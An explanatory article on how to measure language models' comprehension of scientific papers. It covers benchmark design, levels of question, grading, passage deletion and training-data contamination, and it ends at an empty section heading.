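# Can AI models reliably answer questions about scientific papers, and how should such comprehension be measured?

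## How a model is tested on a scientific paper

In question answering over scientific papers, a computer program receives a question about a research article and returns an answer. Since the early 2020s the program has usually been a large language model, which learns to predict the next word from a very large body of text and so can write fluently about almost any subject. Because its answers are fluent, someone who has not read the article can't easily tell a wrong sample size from a right one. Researchers therefore use a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with a scoring rule, to test and compare several models.

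### The parts of a research article

Most articles in the experimental sciences follow the same plan. The abstract summarizes the question, the approach and the main finding in perhaps 200 words. The introduction describes earlier work and the gap the authors want to fill. The methods section describes which patients, animals, materials or data they studied, how many, and which statistical tests they used. The results section gives the outcome, with much of the detail in figures and tables that the text mentions only in passing. In the discussion, the authors interpret the results and acknowledge weaknesses. Many articles also have a supplement or appendix, which can be longer than the article itself and contains extra experiments, full data tables and technical detail. Papers in other fields are organized differently. A mathematics paper consists mostly of definitions and proofs, and a history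 paper may have none of these sections.

Where an answer sits in this structure affects how hard it is to find. The number of participants in a trial is usually stated in the methods. Judging whether the trial was large enough to support its headline claim is harder, since a reader has to consider that number alongside an effect size from a results table and perhaps a caveat from the discussion. Some answers depend on evidence outside the main text. *RPC-Bench* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark on computer science papers, includes a question about what happens to the output of AnimateDiff, a method for turning image generators into video generators, when its developers leave out the first stage of training. Watermarks from the training videos appear in the new ones, which a reader can learn from a figure in the appendix but not from the abstract.

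### Supplied text and training memory

A paper's content can reach a model's answer in two ways. One is through the model's input. The testing software, called the harness, sends the model the paper along with the question. It may send text extracted from the PDF or images of the pages. Many current models accept inputs long enough to hold a whole paper. If the harness doesn't send the whole paper, a search step called retrieval selects the passages that look most relevant, and the model receives only those.

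The other route is training memory. During training, developers adjust billions of numerical parameters so that the model gets better at predicting text, including many papers, abstracts, news stories and online discussions of research. Afterwards the model has no copy of any paper to consult, only what its parameters retain. This memory tends to be strong for material that appeared many times and faint or absent for material that appeared once. A model may therefore give the main finding of a famous paper without being given the text, but get the sample size wrong by producing a number typical of similar studies. It has no memory of a paper that came out after the developers collected their training text.

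A model can draw on both its memory and the supplied text to answer a question, and the answer doesn't show which it used. This matters to a scientist reading a new or obscure paper, because the model then has only the supplied text to rely on. Testers can check for memory by asking the questions without the paper, known as closed-book testing. If the score barely drops, the benchmark was mostly measuring memory.

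### One question from start to finish

For example, one item in Chen and colleagues' benchmark tests a model on *Safe RLHF*, which describes a way to train language models to be helpful without being harmful. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, uses people's ratings of a model's answers to steer its training. The model must say what the experiments showed when the authors compared their method with Constitutional AI, which trains a model against a written list of principles, and Safety SFT, which trains it on examples of safe answers.

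The question began in peer review, when other researchers comment on a manuscript before a conference or journal accepts it. Chen and colleagues collected reviewers' comments and the authors' replies from OpenReview, a website where many computer science conferences publish them. They used language models to rewrite each exchange as a question and an answer. Human annotators then corrected and checked the question-answer pairs used for testing.

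The next part of the test item is the reference answer, or key, which the benchmark treats as correct. The researchers who wrote *Safe RLHF* supplied the key for this item. The key contains a table of win rates, meaning how often each method's output beat a rival's in a direct comparison judged by the language model GPT-4. The helpfulness win rates for the three methods are 71.8%, 40.2% and 53.6%.

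Claude Sonnet 4, which Anthropic released in May 2025, then received the text of the paper and the question. It answered that the comparison with the two other methods was very limited and that the authors had not run comprehensive experiments on it.

The last step is grading. Free-text answers need a grader who can recognise a correct answer in different words, and Chen and colleagues used two further language models, known in this role as LLM judges. Each judge gave every response separate scores from 0 to 5 for correctness, completeness (how much of the reference answer the response covers) and conciseness. Against the reference answer, the example response can get only low scores for correctness and completeness, because it leaves out every win rate and denies that a proper comparison exists. Chen and colleagues present it as a case of hallucination, the usual term for output that conflicts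 with the source or has no basis in it.

The same item shows why testers must choose the version of a paper carefully. Authors often add experiments at a reviewer's request, so an early draft and the published article can differ on the point in question. A response that is wrong about the final paper might be right about the draft. Chen and colleagues collected the final versions and required every answer to appear in them.

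A grade can also depend on things that have little to do with understanding. Another item concerns Eureka, a system in which a language model writes the reward functions that train robots. The model being tested must judge whether Eureka's reward functions are better than human-designed ones by a statistically significant margin, and reply with the single word "true" or "false". The expected answer is "true", but Claude Sonnet 4 replied "FalseTrue", which the required format does not allow. Chen and colleagues note that failures of this kind lowered some models' accuracy. The grade alone does not show whether the model misread the paper or mishandled the instruction.

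A benchmark repeats these steps many times and averages the grades. The test portion of this one has 2,787 questions on 200 papers.

### How scientists use these models

Scientists already rely on language models for reading. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed more than half a million scientific messages that 1,819 academic scientists had sent to ChatGPT. Reading and writing together made up over half of the average scientist's messages. Reading and learning took 28% and writing and communication 27%, according to 智东西's *科学家拿AI干什么？* (2026), a Chinese technology-news account of the study. "Reading and learning" covers more than questions about a particular paper, so the 28% does not measure how often scientists ask such questions.

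All three of the study's authors work for OpenAI, one of them as a paid contractor, and the scientists had enrolled in a plan that gave them free access. *58万条ChatGPT消息揭示科学家如何使用AI* (许, 2026) reports two further limits raised by other researchers: the participants were already interested in AI, and OpenAI sorted the messages by software without anyone reading them, which protected the scientists' privacy but ruled out a check by hand. The study is good evidence that keen users bring their reading to ChatGPT, but weaker evidence about scientists in general.

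Users report losing time to errors in the answers. OpenAI also surveyed 251 of the participants. Of those who answered a question about difficulties, 45.4% named the time they spent checking and correcting output, more than named any other problem. Liao and colleagues found that scientists followed up on about a third of their requests to ask for clarification, checking or revision. In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) report a survey of more than 600 scientists by Google and its partners. Nearly half used AI every day, and respondents reported spending substantial time verifying its output. A scientist who has to reread the paper to confirm each answer loses most of the time saved. A good benchmark could show which kinds of question need that check.

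The stakes are higher in peer review, where a misreading can count against somebody else's work. Xu reported that more than a quarter of the scientists in the OpenAI study used ChatGPT to assess manuscripts, although many journals restrict or forbid it. A manuscript under review is usually too new to be in the model's training data, so the quality of the assessment depends on how well the model handles the supplied text.

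### History

These tests are recent, and over time they have come to use longer texts and more open answers. In 2019 Qiao Jin and colleagues released PubMedQA, which gives a model the abstract of a biomedical article without its conclusion and asks a question to be answered yes, no or maybe. Pradeep Dasigi and colleagues moved to full papers in 2021 with QASPER, a set of 5,049 questions about research on language processing. In 2023 Jakub Lála and colleagues built LitQA to test PaperQA, their program for answering questions from the literature. LitQA's multiple-choice questions come without the paper, so a system has to find the right one first. The sets from 2025 and 2026 are harder in several ways. PeerQA (2025) uses questions that peer reviewers asked about the papers. *PaperMind* (Zhao, Wei and colleagues, 2026) has models write captions for figures, interpret experimental results, combine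 a paper with outside sources and answer reviewers' criticisms. *LitTraceQA* (2026) requires three linked outputs for each question: the right papers, the location of the evidence and the answer.

### Two scores that seem to conflict

Two of the 2026 benchmarks give very different impressions of how well models read. *ResearchQA* (Imran and Solanky, 2026) tested eight models on 100 questions from a larger set that covers papers in eight fields. An LLM judge rated the factual accuracy of each answer from 1 to 5, and the models' averages ran from 4.745, for the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, to 5.000. Completeness was nearly as high, between 4.571 and 4.980. Imran and Solanky concluded that current models are "uniformly correct on the kinds of factual claims the dataset asks about", although the models differed widely in how well they backed their answers with quotations from the paper.

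Chen and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion, writing that no model fully comprehends research papers. On their free-text questions, the best model, GPT-5 (August 2025 version), scored 68.2 out of 100 for correctness and completeness combined, followed by Gemini 2.5 Pro with 60.8 and Claude Sonnet 4 with 58.5. When Chen and colleagues also counted conciseness, GPT-5's score fell to 37.5. Because these scores average partial marks, 68.2 means that GPT-5's typical answer fell well short of the answer key, not that it got 68% of the questions right.

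The difference in the models' ages surely explains some of the gap between the two tests, but not all of it. Imran and Solanky ran newer systems, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but they also ran GPT-4.1, which OpenAI released in April 2025, four months before GPT-5. GPT-4.1 came close to full marks, averaging 4.910 for factual accuracy and 4.730 for completeness, while GPT-5 lost nearly a third of the marks on Chen and colleagues' benchmark. One model, GLM-4.7 from the Chinese company Z.ai, took both tests. Imran and Solanky's judge gave it averages of 4.906 for factual accuracy and 4.875 for completeness, but it scored 53.0 out of 100 for correctness and completeness combined on Chen and colleagues' questions.

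Much of the remainder must come from the tests themselves, which differ in their papers, questions, reference answers and grading. The questions, for example, come from different sources. Imran and Solanky had a language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, write both the questions and the reference answers from the text of each paper. Chen and colleagues started from reviewers' comments, which tend to ask about whatever is unclear or unconvincing in a manuscript.

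## Deciding what counts as understanding: stated facts, combined facts and implications

The gap between the two benchmarks comes partly from what their questions require of a reader. Finding a sample size and judging whether it is large enough can both be called "understanding", so benchmark builders have to decide which ability their questions will test. It helps to sort the questions into levels and report a score for each level.

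### Three levels of question

A stated-fact question has its answer in one passage of the paper. *Automatic Inter-document Multi-hop Scientific QA Generation* (2026) applies a strict version of this rule when using a language model to write such questions. The model gets a single paragraph and must copy out the shortest unbroken stretch of text that supports the answer, without using inference or outside knowledge.

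An integration question requires the reader to combine two or more separate passages, tables or figures. *DocHop-QA* (2025), a benchmark on biomedical articles, distinguishes a fan pattern from a chain pattern. In a fan, the reader gathers pieces that don't depend on one another, such as the side effects of four drugs from four paragraphs. In a chain, the reader needs one piece to know where to look for the next. For example, a table might label a group of patients "B2", and the reader has to go to the methods section to learn which drug that group received.

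An implication question has an answer that follows from the paper but isn't stated in it. This definition overlaps with the one for integration questions, because a total that a reader adds up from two tables isn't stated in the paper either. The difference is that the wording of an integration question specifies what to do with the facts, such as adding certain numbers or comparing certain groups, while an implication question requires the reader to notice which facts matter and work out what they mean for the claim.

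Schoolteachers sort reading questions in much the same way. Corwin's *Question-Answer Relationship Comparison Chart* has a "Right There" type, a "Think and Search" type for answers spread over several places, and an "Author and You" type for answers the author only implies. ReadWriteThink's *A Guide to Question–Answer Relationships* gives examples from a children's book set in Afghanistan. Asking where the secret school was is a "Right There" question, while asking what changed after soldiers took the city of Herat is a "Think and Search" question.

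In the teachers' scheme, readers answer questions of the implied type by combining the text with background knowledge. Implication questions about research papers also require this, so they test knowledge of the subject as well as reading. Benchmarks differ in how much outside knowledge they allow. Chen and colleagues instruct models to answer only from the paper. *SciDQA* (2024), which also takes its questions from peer reviews on OpenReview, is designed for readers who combine the paper with some background knowledge.

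### An invented trial

In an invented trial, researchers test a new pain treatment on 200 patients. They assign 100 to the treatment and 100 to a control group, and report this in the methods section. Before the trial ends, 30 patients leave the treatment group and 10 leave the control group, which the researchers mention only in the supplement. Their results table covers only the patients who stayed, called completers. Of these, 42 of the 70 on the treatment (60%) and 45 of the 90 in the control group (50%) had pain relief. In the abstract, the researchers give the two percentages and claim that the treatment relieves more patients.

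| Level | Question | Answer | What the reader needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated fact | What percentage of completers on the treatment had relief? | 60% | The results table or the abstract |
| Integration | What percentage of each group left early? | 30% of the treatment group and 10% of the control group | The group sizes from the methods section and the departures from the supplement |
| Implication | Is the claim that the treatment relieves more patients correct? | The trial does not settle it | The group sizes, the results and the realization that the missing patients matter |

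Patients often leave a pain trial because the treatment isn't helping or is making them ill. If none of the 40 patients who left had any relief, then the treatment relieved 42 of the 100 patients assigned to it (42%), compared with 45 of 100 (45%) in the control group, which reverses the headline result.

That assumption could be wrong. If all the patients who left had found relief, the figures would be 72% for the treatment and 55% for the control group. The paper gives no way to choose between these cases, so a good answer explains that the result depends on the missing patients rather than declaring the treatment worse.

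A model could answer the first two questions in the table perfectly and then answer the last one by repeating the abstract's claim. A doctor who relied on that last answer would be misled about the treatment, even though every number in the answer was right.

An implication can follow from a single passage. If a methods section states that every patient was over 65, a reader can infer that the trial did not test the treatment on younger adults. The number of passages needed to answer a question is therefore separate from whether the paper states the answer.

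Some questions have no answer at any level because they rest on a false premise. Nobody in the invented trial received a double dose, so a model asked how much relief the double dose gave should point out the mistake.

### Three meanings of "recall"

Discussions of these levels often depend on the meaning of "recall", which researchers use in three senses, one of which is memory from training. A model recalls in this sense when it gives the 60% figure without seeing the paper. Chen and colleagues use the word this way when they argue that remembering isolated content is generally not enough to answer their questions.

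In research on search, recall is the share of the relevant passages that a system finds. If a tester marks three passages of the invented paper as relevant and the search returns two of them, recall is 67%. A system can have high recall without judging relevance well. In *QASA* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark of 1,798 questions on artificial intelligence papers, models had to pick out the paragraphs that held evidence for each question. Galactica, a model trained largely on scientific papers, reached a recall of 94.3% by accepting almost every paragraph, and only 18.7% of the paragraphs it picked were relevant.

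The third sense is completeness, which Chen and colleagues describe as "akin to recall". An answer to the implication question might be correct but incomplete if it mentions the missing patients without giving figures.

Even within one sense of recall, the figure can be ambiguous. Imran and Solanky first measured citation recall, the fraction of the expected passages that a model quoted. For many questions, several passages supported the answer equally well, so a low figure could mean that the model had missed a section it needed or only that it had quoted one of several equally good passages. They replaced the measure with one that checks whether the model quoted a suitable passage from each required section. Calling the three senses of recall memory, passage-finding and completeness avoids most of the confusion.

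### How published benchmarks classify questions

Chen and colleagues classify their questions by question word and by the part of the research they concern. The questions cover concepts, methods, experiments and claim verification, where the model judges a statement true or false. Adding up their categories gives about 26% "what" questions, 17% "how", 20% "why", 12% comparisons between methods and 25% claim verification. They describe going from "what" to "how" to "why" as moving from basic concepts towards deeper reasoning.

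The question word is a poor guide to the level, though. The "what" group includes calculations and questions about how changing an experiment could affect its results, which may call for integration or inference. One of the "why" examples requires the model to name the major errors that the developers of a screen-operating system identified in section 5.1 of their paper, which is a stated-fact question or close to it. True-or-false claims can belong to any level, because true-or-false is a format for the answer.

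Imran and Solanky sort questions mainly by where the evidence is in the paper. Lookup questions draw on exactly one section. Multi-hop questions draw on at least two distant sections, and the question writer must add a sentence explaining how the pieces connect. Comprehension questions are about themes, methods, implications or criticism and draw on one or two sections. Adversarial questions have a false premise or are about something the paper does not cover.

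Lookup corresponds to the stated-fact level and multi-hop roughly to integration, but implications have no category of their own. Some fall under comprehension, alongside questions about a paper's critique of earlier work, which is stated in the text. Others fall under multi-hop, which Imran and Solanky use both for computing a number from several sections and for checking whether a caveat in the discussion undermines a headline claim. A model could do well on the arithmetic and badly on the caveats, and a single multi-hop score wouldn't show the difference.

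Lee and colleagues based their benchmark's question types on 127 questions that ten readers raised while thinking aloud as they read papers. They sorted these questions with the help of earlier work on the questions students ask in tutoring. Surface questions check basic content (30.7% of the benchmark), testing questions cover examples, quantities, meanings and comparisons (30.0%), and deep questions deal with causes, goals and reasons (39.4%).

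Some deep questions are about implications. One reader asked what a model trained for reading comprehension would do if its text contained false information. The annotator reasoned that the model would probably repeat the false information, since its developers were training it to answer from the text and not to judge what is true. But the examples of deep questions also include one about which metrics the authors used in two experiments, which a reader can look up in the paper.

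Surface questions also needed the most pieces of evidence, 1.73 on average, against 1.66 for testing questions and 1.63 for deep ones. The differences are small, but they go against the idea that deeper questions draw on more of the paper. Surface questions can also require careful reading to notice discrepancies in a paper. For one such question, the annotator had to list the neural networks used in the experiments on DeepFool, a method for fooling image classifiers. The annotator found six, although the paper's conclusion gives the number as eight.

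The published definitions give these labels to the questions about the invented trial:

| Question | Imran and Solanky | Chen and colleagues | Lee and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| What percentage of completers on the treatment had relief? | Lookup | What | Testing |
| What percentage of each group left early? | Multi-hop | What | Testing |
| Is the claim that the treatment relieves more patients correct? | Multi-hop | Claim verification if the authors address the point, otherwise excluded | Surface |

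Lee and colleagues' scheme classifies the hardest of the three questions as "surface", its lowest category, because that category includes questions of the form "Is this true?". The same question would count as "deep" if it were reworded as "How do the results support the claim?".

People can apply these schemes consistently. Chen and colleagues measured agreement on the choice of category with Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement, and found 0.72 among annotators and 0.78 among reviewers. Lee and colleagues checked 100 questions and found that 89% of the labels matched those of two experts. High agreement shows that the definitions are clear enough to follow, but not that questions in a higher category demand more understanding. Imran and Solanky's approach is the most useful of the three for judging whether to trust a model's answer, because anyone can check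 a label against the paper. However, it needs a separate category for implications.

### "Why" questions with written answers

Chen and colleagues require the final paper to contain every answer. This is a problem for their "why" questions, because the model may only have to find the paper's explanation.

One of their examples concerns RAFT, a method for training language models to answer questions from a specialized set of documents. The model must explain why the developers did not test RAFT on text-to-SQL (turning plain-language requests into database queries) or on question answering that requires reasoning. The reference answer is that these tests fall outside the paper's scope. A model can reach this answer by finding the passage where the developers describe their aim.

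When GPT-5 received the paper as text, it disputed the question's premise. It replied that the developers had tested RAFT on a reasoning task, HotpotQA, whose questions are meant to require facts from two different passages. The reference answer does not allow for this objection. When GPT-5 received images of the pages instead, it accepted the premise and attributed the omission to the paper's scope. Chen and colleagues commended the image-based responses to this question for their consistency with the reference answer. A grader who compares responses only with the reference answer could therefore prefer the less critical one.

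Under this rule, a question's level can also change when the paper is revised. A reviewer of a draft may ask about something the authors haven't considered, which makes it an implication question. If the authors add their answer to the final paper, it becomes a stated-fact question for a model that receives that version. Likewise, the implication question about the invented trial would have been a stated-fact question if the researchers had reported that the advantage disappears when patients who left count as unrelieved.

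The main argument for the rule is that it lets other people check the answers. An annotator can find the relevant passage and confirm the key. At this stage, Chen and colleagues' reviewers removed 8.87% of the items because they were poor or could not be answered from the paper alone. Without such a rule, a benchmark can include many questions that nobody can answer from the paper. Lee and colleagues moved 244 of their 1,798 questions, nearly one in seven, into a separate file for this reason after submitting their article. Experts judged 90% of a sample of 100 of their answers correct, which suggests that about one key in ten would cause a correct response to be marked wrong.

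Implication questions are also hard to grade because they can have several good answers. The invented trial has a weakness besides the missing patients. With 160 patients completing the trial, a gap of ten percentage points or more would arise by chance about one time in five even if the treatment and the control worked equally well. A response that raised this point instead of the missing patients would be reasonable, but a grader whose key mentioned only the missing patients would mark it wrong.

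The argument against the rule is that it excludes the questions on which readers most need help. Authors seldom write that their own main claim fails, so the question about the invented trial would pass the filter only if the researchers had already admitted the problem. Chen and colleagues regard the original authors as an authoritative source of answers, which is fair for questions about what the authors did and why they chose a method. But authors have an interest in the answer when the question is whether the evidence supports their claims, and a model that repeats their view would get full marks.

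Chen and colleagues defend their approach by saying that they wanted to avoid subjective or speculative questions, and that a model still has to locate, combine and reason about information. Their models did worse on the analysis of experiments than on basic concepts, so the "why" questions are not trivial. But the lower scores don't prove that the questions test inference, because a longer search or an answer key with more parts would also lower them.

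A question writer can make an implication checkable by stating the assumption behind it. For the invented trial, the question could be which group had more relief if none of the patients who left had any. The one right answer is the control group, by 45% to 42%. But the original question tested whether the model would notice that the missing patients matter, and the new wording gives that away, so it is now an integration question. Alternatively, the question can stay open and experts can list the acceptable answers in advance, which takes more work. Chen and colleagues' rule suits a test of whether a model can find and report a paper's account of its own work. A high score under that rule is weak evidence that the model can judge the account.

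### Sorting questions by deleting passages

A question labelled as integration may not require combining facts, because readers often find a shortcut. One way to check is to delete a passage and see whether a reader can still answer. Min, Wallace and colleagues (2019) did this with HotpotQA in *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning*. Each question in the version they studied comes with ten Wikipedia paragraphs, two that the reader should need and eight added to make the task harder.

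In one example, the reader must give the former name of the animal that a nature reserve protects. One paragraph says that the reserve protects bonobos, and another says that the bonobo used to be called the pygmy chimpanzee. Since only one of the ten paragraphs describes an animal, a reader can answer from that paragraph alone, without reading about the reserve.

Min and colleagues gave graduate students 200 such linked questions but withheld one of the two paragraphs each question was meant to require. The students scored 82.1 out of 100 for overlap with the reference answer, compared with 87.4 for another group given all ten paragraphs. The researchers then examined 100 questions by hand and found that only 27 needed both paragraphs. In 35, the other paragraphs were too weak to mislead anyone, usually because only one paragraph contained the right type of answer. Another 26 gave more clues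 than a reader needed, and 8 could be answered from a single sentence. They excluded the remaining 4 for faulty or ambiguous answers.

Recent models show the same pattern. In *REALHOP*, Tao, Yuan and colleagues (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Flash, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Qwen 3.7 Max on HotpotQA and two similar sets, MuSiQue and 2WikiMultiHopQA. For each question that a model answered correctly with the full text, they deleted the evidence for one step at a time. The models then failed after an average of 16.6% of deletions on HotpotQA, 17.0% on 2WikiMultiHopQA and 27.4% on MuSiQue. Deleting a similar amount of background text instead left accuracy almost unchanged.

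Tao and colleagues distinguish two ways a passage can be necessary for answering a question, which labels such as "multi-hop" do not separate. A passage is conceptually necessary if the rest of the text doesn't contain enough information to reach the answer. It is behaviorally necessary for a particular model if that model answers correctly with the passage and incorrectly without it. The two can differ because a model may remember the missing fact from training or guess the answer from the wording. The result of deleting a passage and testing a model therefore depends on both the question and the model. A tester who wants to classify the question alone needs a reader who doesn't already know the answer.

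Question writers can remove many of the shortcuts. For 790 MuSiQue questions, Tao and colleagues replaced real names with invented ones, rewrote the evidence and added complete false trails that led to wrong answers. Deleting evidence then stopped the models from answering correctly in 94.4% of cases on average, compared with 27.4% before the changes. With the full text, the models still answered between 68.5% and 83.5% of the questions correctly. On a subset of 73 questions, the share of cases in which deletions had this effect rose from 23.3% to 57.9% with the invented names and rewritten evidence alone, and to 91.3% with the false trails added. The models had probably coped so well with missing evidence partly because they remembered facts.

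These percentages come from general-knowledge questions, so they don't show how many questions about research papers have shortcuts. Tao and colleagues also caution that their measure shows whether a model still answers correctly after text is deleted, not whether it used the passage internally. They ran most of the comparisons only once.

Research papers pose a further problem because they repeat information. In the invented trial, deleting the results table doesn't stop a reader from reporting the 60% figure, since the abstract gives it too. Deletion can also mislead on the question about the percentage of each group that left, because a reader can still answer it after any single passage is deleted, even though answering it requires combining passages. Without the supplement, a reader can subtract the 70 and 90 completers from the 100 patients in each group to find how many left. Without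 the methods section, the reader can add the 30 and 10 departures to the completers to recover the group sizes.

It is therefore better to start by asking how many passages the answer needs. If one passage is enough, the question is at the stated-fact level, however many times the paper repeats the fact. If the answer needs at least two passages and the wording tells the reader how to combine them, the question is an integration question. The tester should then delete every copy of one piece of evidence, along with anything that would let a reader reconstruct it, and confirm that a reader new to the paper can no longer answer. Imran and Solanky's dataset would make this easier because it lists up to three alternative quotations for each required section, but the lists are not exhaustive, so someone still has to search the paper for others.

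Deleting passages shows which ones an answer depends on, but not whether the answer is stated in the paper, so it cannot identify implication questions. To identify them, the tester has to write out the expected answer and search the whole paper for it, including the discussion and the supplement. If the answer is stated anywhere, a model can succeed by finding the sentence.

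## Choosing papers so that the test measures reading and not memory

A model may not need to find the answer in a paper's text if its training data included the paper or the test question, a problem called contamination. Niimi (2025), in *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models*, notes that the training text for Meta's LLaMA included papers from arXiv, a website where researchers post their work, often before a journal accepts it. Leaving out the paper itself would not be enough, because the training data may still include its abstract from an index page or a blog post about it. If questions come from public peer reviews, the training data may also include the original exchange between reviewer and author.

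Testers can separate reading from memory by asking the questions without the paper, choosing papers the model is unlikely to know, or altering the paper they supply.

### Asking the questions without the paper

The simplest check is a closed-book run, in which models answer the questions without the document. In *MGAL* (2026), a benchmark of questions about long documents, 12 models averaged 73% with the document and 31% without it. The models could still give the widely known target year for a malaria goal, 2030, in the closed-book run. But when a question asked how many obstacles a document described, the closed-book answer was "many", while the document listed two.

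The gap can be much smaller for research papers. *SciDQA* tested models on its peer-review questions in four ways. GPT-4o averaged 48.5 out of 100 with the question alone, 50.6 with the title and abstract added, 46.6 with three retrieved passages and 54.0 with the full text. Seven of the other models scored about the same or worse when they received text from the paper. These averages combine word-overlap measures with ratings by LLM judges, both of which give some credit to a plausible general answer. The annotators had also added context to some questions to make them understandable alone, which helps a model that hasn't seen the paper. So although the full text added little to GPT-4o's score, the 48.5 doesn't measure how much the model remembered.

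A closed-book score also depends on the instructions. *From Crawled to Published* (2025) compares a prompt that forbids the model from using its own knowledge with one that asks it to use that knowledge. The first prompt measures only how often the model disobeys, so it understates what the model knows. A tester looking for contamination should ask for the model's best guess.

A model that answers a question correctly without being shown the paper may have remembered the paper, worked out the answer from its knowledge of the subject, or guessed, which succeeds one time in four on a question with four options. A wrong answer doesn't rule out memory, because a model that can't recall a result from the question alone might recall it after seeing the paper's title and opening pages.

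### The share of the gain that comes from reading

The difference between the two scores is hard to compare across models, because a model with a high closed-book score has less room to improve. A better measure is the reading gain, the share of the available improvement that the model achieves when it receives the paper:

reading gain = (score with paper − closed-book score) / (1 − closed-book score)

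Suppose a model scores 85% with the paper and 60% without it. It could have gained 40 points from the paper and gained 25, so its reading gain is 0.25 / 0.40 = 0.625. A second model that goes from 20% to 45% also improves by 25 points, but it could have gained 80, so its reading gain is 0.31. The average scores in *MGAL* give a reading gain of 0.61, and GPT-4o's average scores on *SciDQA* give 0.11.

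The formula assumes that a perfect reader would score 100%, which is false if some answer keys are wrong. If one key in ten is wrong, a perfect reader would score about 90%, and the first model would have gained 25 of 30 possible points, or 0.83. The *SciDQA* figure has the same problem, because even an excellent answer gets less than full marks for word overlap with the key. The result is also unstable when the closed-book score is high. On a 100-question test, a rise from 96% to 98% gives a reading gain of 0.5 from just two questions.

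The formula uses only totals, so it hides questions that the model got right without the paper and wrong with it. The first model might have kept 58 of its 60 correct closed-book answers and added 27 new ones. In that case, it correctly answered 27 of the 40 questions it had missed, or 0.675, but got two wrong that it had answered correctly without the paper. Comparing the two runs question by question shows both the gains and the losses.

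An average can also hide differences between subjects. *PaperSearchQA* (2026) tests small models on questions built from biomedical papers, with and without retrieval. Retrieval raised the score of a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5 from 18% to 45% on genetic mutations, but only from 26% to 30% on methods and resources. The reading gains are 0.33 and 0.05. The second gain could be low because the search missed the right passage, not because the model failed to read it.

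### Papers newer than the training data

Testers can avoid the problem by using papers that appeared after the developers finished collecting training text, but that date can be hard to find. Developers may publish two dates. For Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic gives February 2025 as the end of the model's reliable knowledge and July 2025 as the end of its training data. *FinCutBench* (2026), which estimates the cutoff from questions about finance, also puts it in February. A paper from April 2025 would look new by the February date but could still be in the training data, so testers should use the later date.

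Some developers give no overall cutoff date for their models. *LLMLagBench* (2025), which uses questions about dated events, shows that a single model can have several partial cutoffs from different phases of training, and that declared dates can be wrong by months or years. Testers also need to check the date of each paper they choose, because a journal article may have been online as a preprint long before. If the harness allows web search, they also have to block pages that contain the answers. A benchmark that is safe for today's models may be contaminated for next year's, which may have been trained on its papers.

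### Scores before and after the cutoff

Many researchers use a model's training cutoff to detect contamination in existing benchmarks. They compare its scores on questions from before and after that date, and interpret a drop as a sign that the earlier questions, or close copies, were in its training data. Zhang, Dev and colleagues (2026) found in *Test of Time*, presented at the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics, that the drop can appear or disappear depending on how the questions are written.

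Zhang and colleagues started from 20,277 mathematics and physics papers posted on arXiv between May 2023 and June 2025. OpenAI's o4-mini turned theorems from the papers into questions with a single definite answer that took at least five steps to reach. GPT-4.1 filtered out trivial and duplicate questions, and people checked the remaining 1,690 and removed 47. The final 1,643 questions came from 1,098 papers, spread roughly evenly over the 26 months. The team then tested eight models without web search, two each from DeepSeek, OpenAI, Google and Meta, with knowledge cutoffs between October 2023 and January 2025.

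The models' scores rose by 2.19 percentage points on average after the cutoff (95% confidence interval 0.61 to 3.78), whereas they should have fallen if the models had been relying on memory of the papers. All eight models improved in physics, by 0.4 to 5.9 points. In mathematics six improved, while Llama 3.3 70B fell by 5.2 points and o3-mini by 3.5. The average treats each model's result in each subject as a separate observation, 16 in all. But all the models answered the same questions, so easier late papers would raise all their scores together, and the evidence for a general rise is weaker than it appears from the interval.

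Zhang and colleagues then wrote a second kind of question from 400 of the same papers, blanking out five meaningful terms in each abstract for the model to fill in. An LLM judge that agreed with human graders 94% of the time scored the answers. All three models they tested scored lower on papers from after the cutoff. The table gives each model's change in accuracy in percentage points.

| Model | Multi-step questions, mathematics | Multi-step questions, physics | Blanks in abstracts |
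|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | +1.6 | +3.7 | −0.7 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | +1.5 | +5.1 | −2.3 |
| Llama 4 Scout | +4.1 | +2.5 | −1.5 |

The drops are small, and o4-mini's is less than one blank in a hundred. Three other models had larger drops on abstracts from an earlier set of mathematics papers: 3.8 points for GPT-4o-mini, 5.3 for Llama 3.1 405B and 3.5 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Rewording had a similar effect outside research papers. GPT-4 and GPT-4o had shown a clear fall on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems labelled by date. They no longer did after o4-mini changed the names, settings and test values in 400 of the problems but kept the solutions. On multiple-choice questions about news events from Wikipedia, rewording turned GPT-4's fall of 1.0 points into a rise of 2.8, but only reduced GPT-4o-mini's fall from 7.6 points to 5.0.

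A flat line after the cutoff might mean that the models had never seen the papers. To test this, Zhang and colleagues used OLMo 2, an open model whose training data is public, and chose 40 arXiv papers known to be in that data. They used influence functions to estimate how strongly each of 10,000 training documents had affected the model's output on a question. The source paper was the most influential document for 77.5% of the blanked abstracts and among the top three for all of them. For the multi-step questions written by a model, the figures were 17.5% and 25%. The sample is small, and influence doesn't prove that the model recalled the answer. Shared wording may account for part of the difference, since the blanked text is almost a copy of the training document.

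Zhang and colleagues therefore warn that contamination may be present even if scores don't fall on newer papers. They can't explain the rise, but suggest that the growing number of arXiv papers may include more trivial ones, which would make later questions easier. Easier questions can hide the effect of memorization. If memorization adds two points on the older papers and the newer papers are three points easier, the score still rises by one point. Newer papers may also be harder or cover subjects that the model knows less about, which would lower the score even if it had memorized nothing.

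This weakens two of the defences that Chen and colleagues offer for their benchmark, which consists of rewritten peer-review questions. They argue that rewriting reduces the chance that a model has memorized the question and answer. That is reasonable for the exact wording, but the model may still know the paper. They also argue that if memory mattered most, newer models would do steadily better, whereas GPT-5.2 scored lower overall than GPT-5. But a newer model can remember more and still score lower for other reasons, such as giving longer answers on a test that penalizes length. Their test papers date from 2024 and GPT-5 came out in August 2025, so it may have seen them in training. A closed-book run would test for this more directly than either argument.

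### Questions built from masked citations

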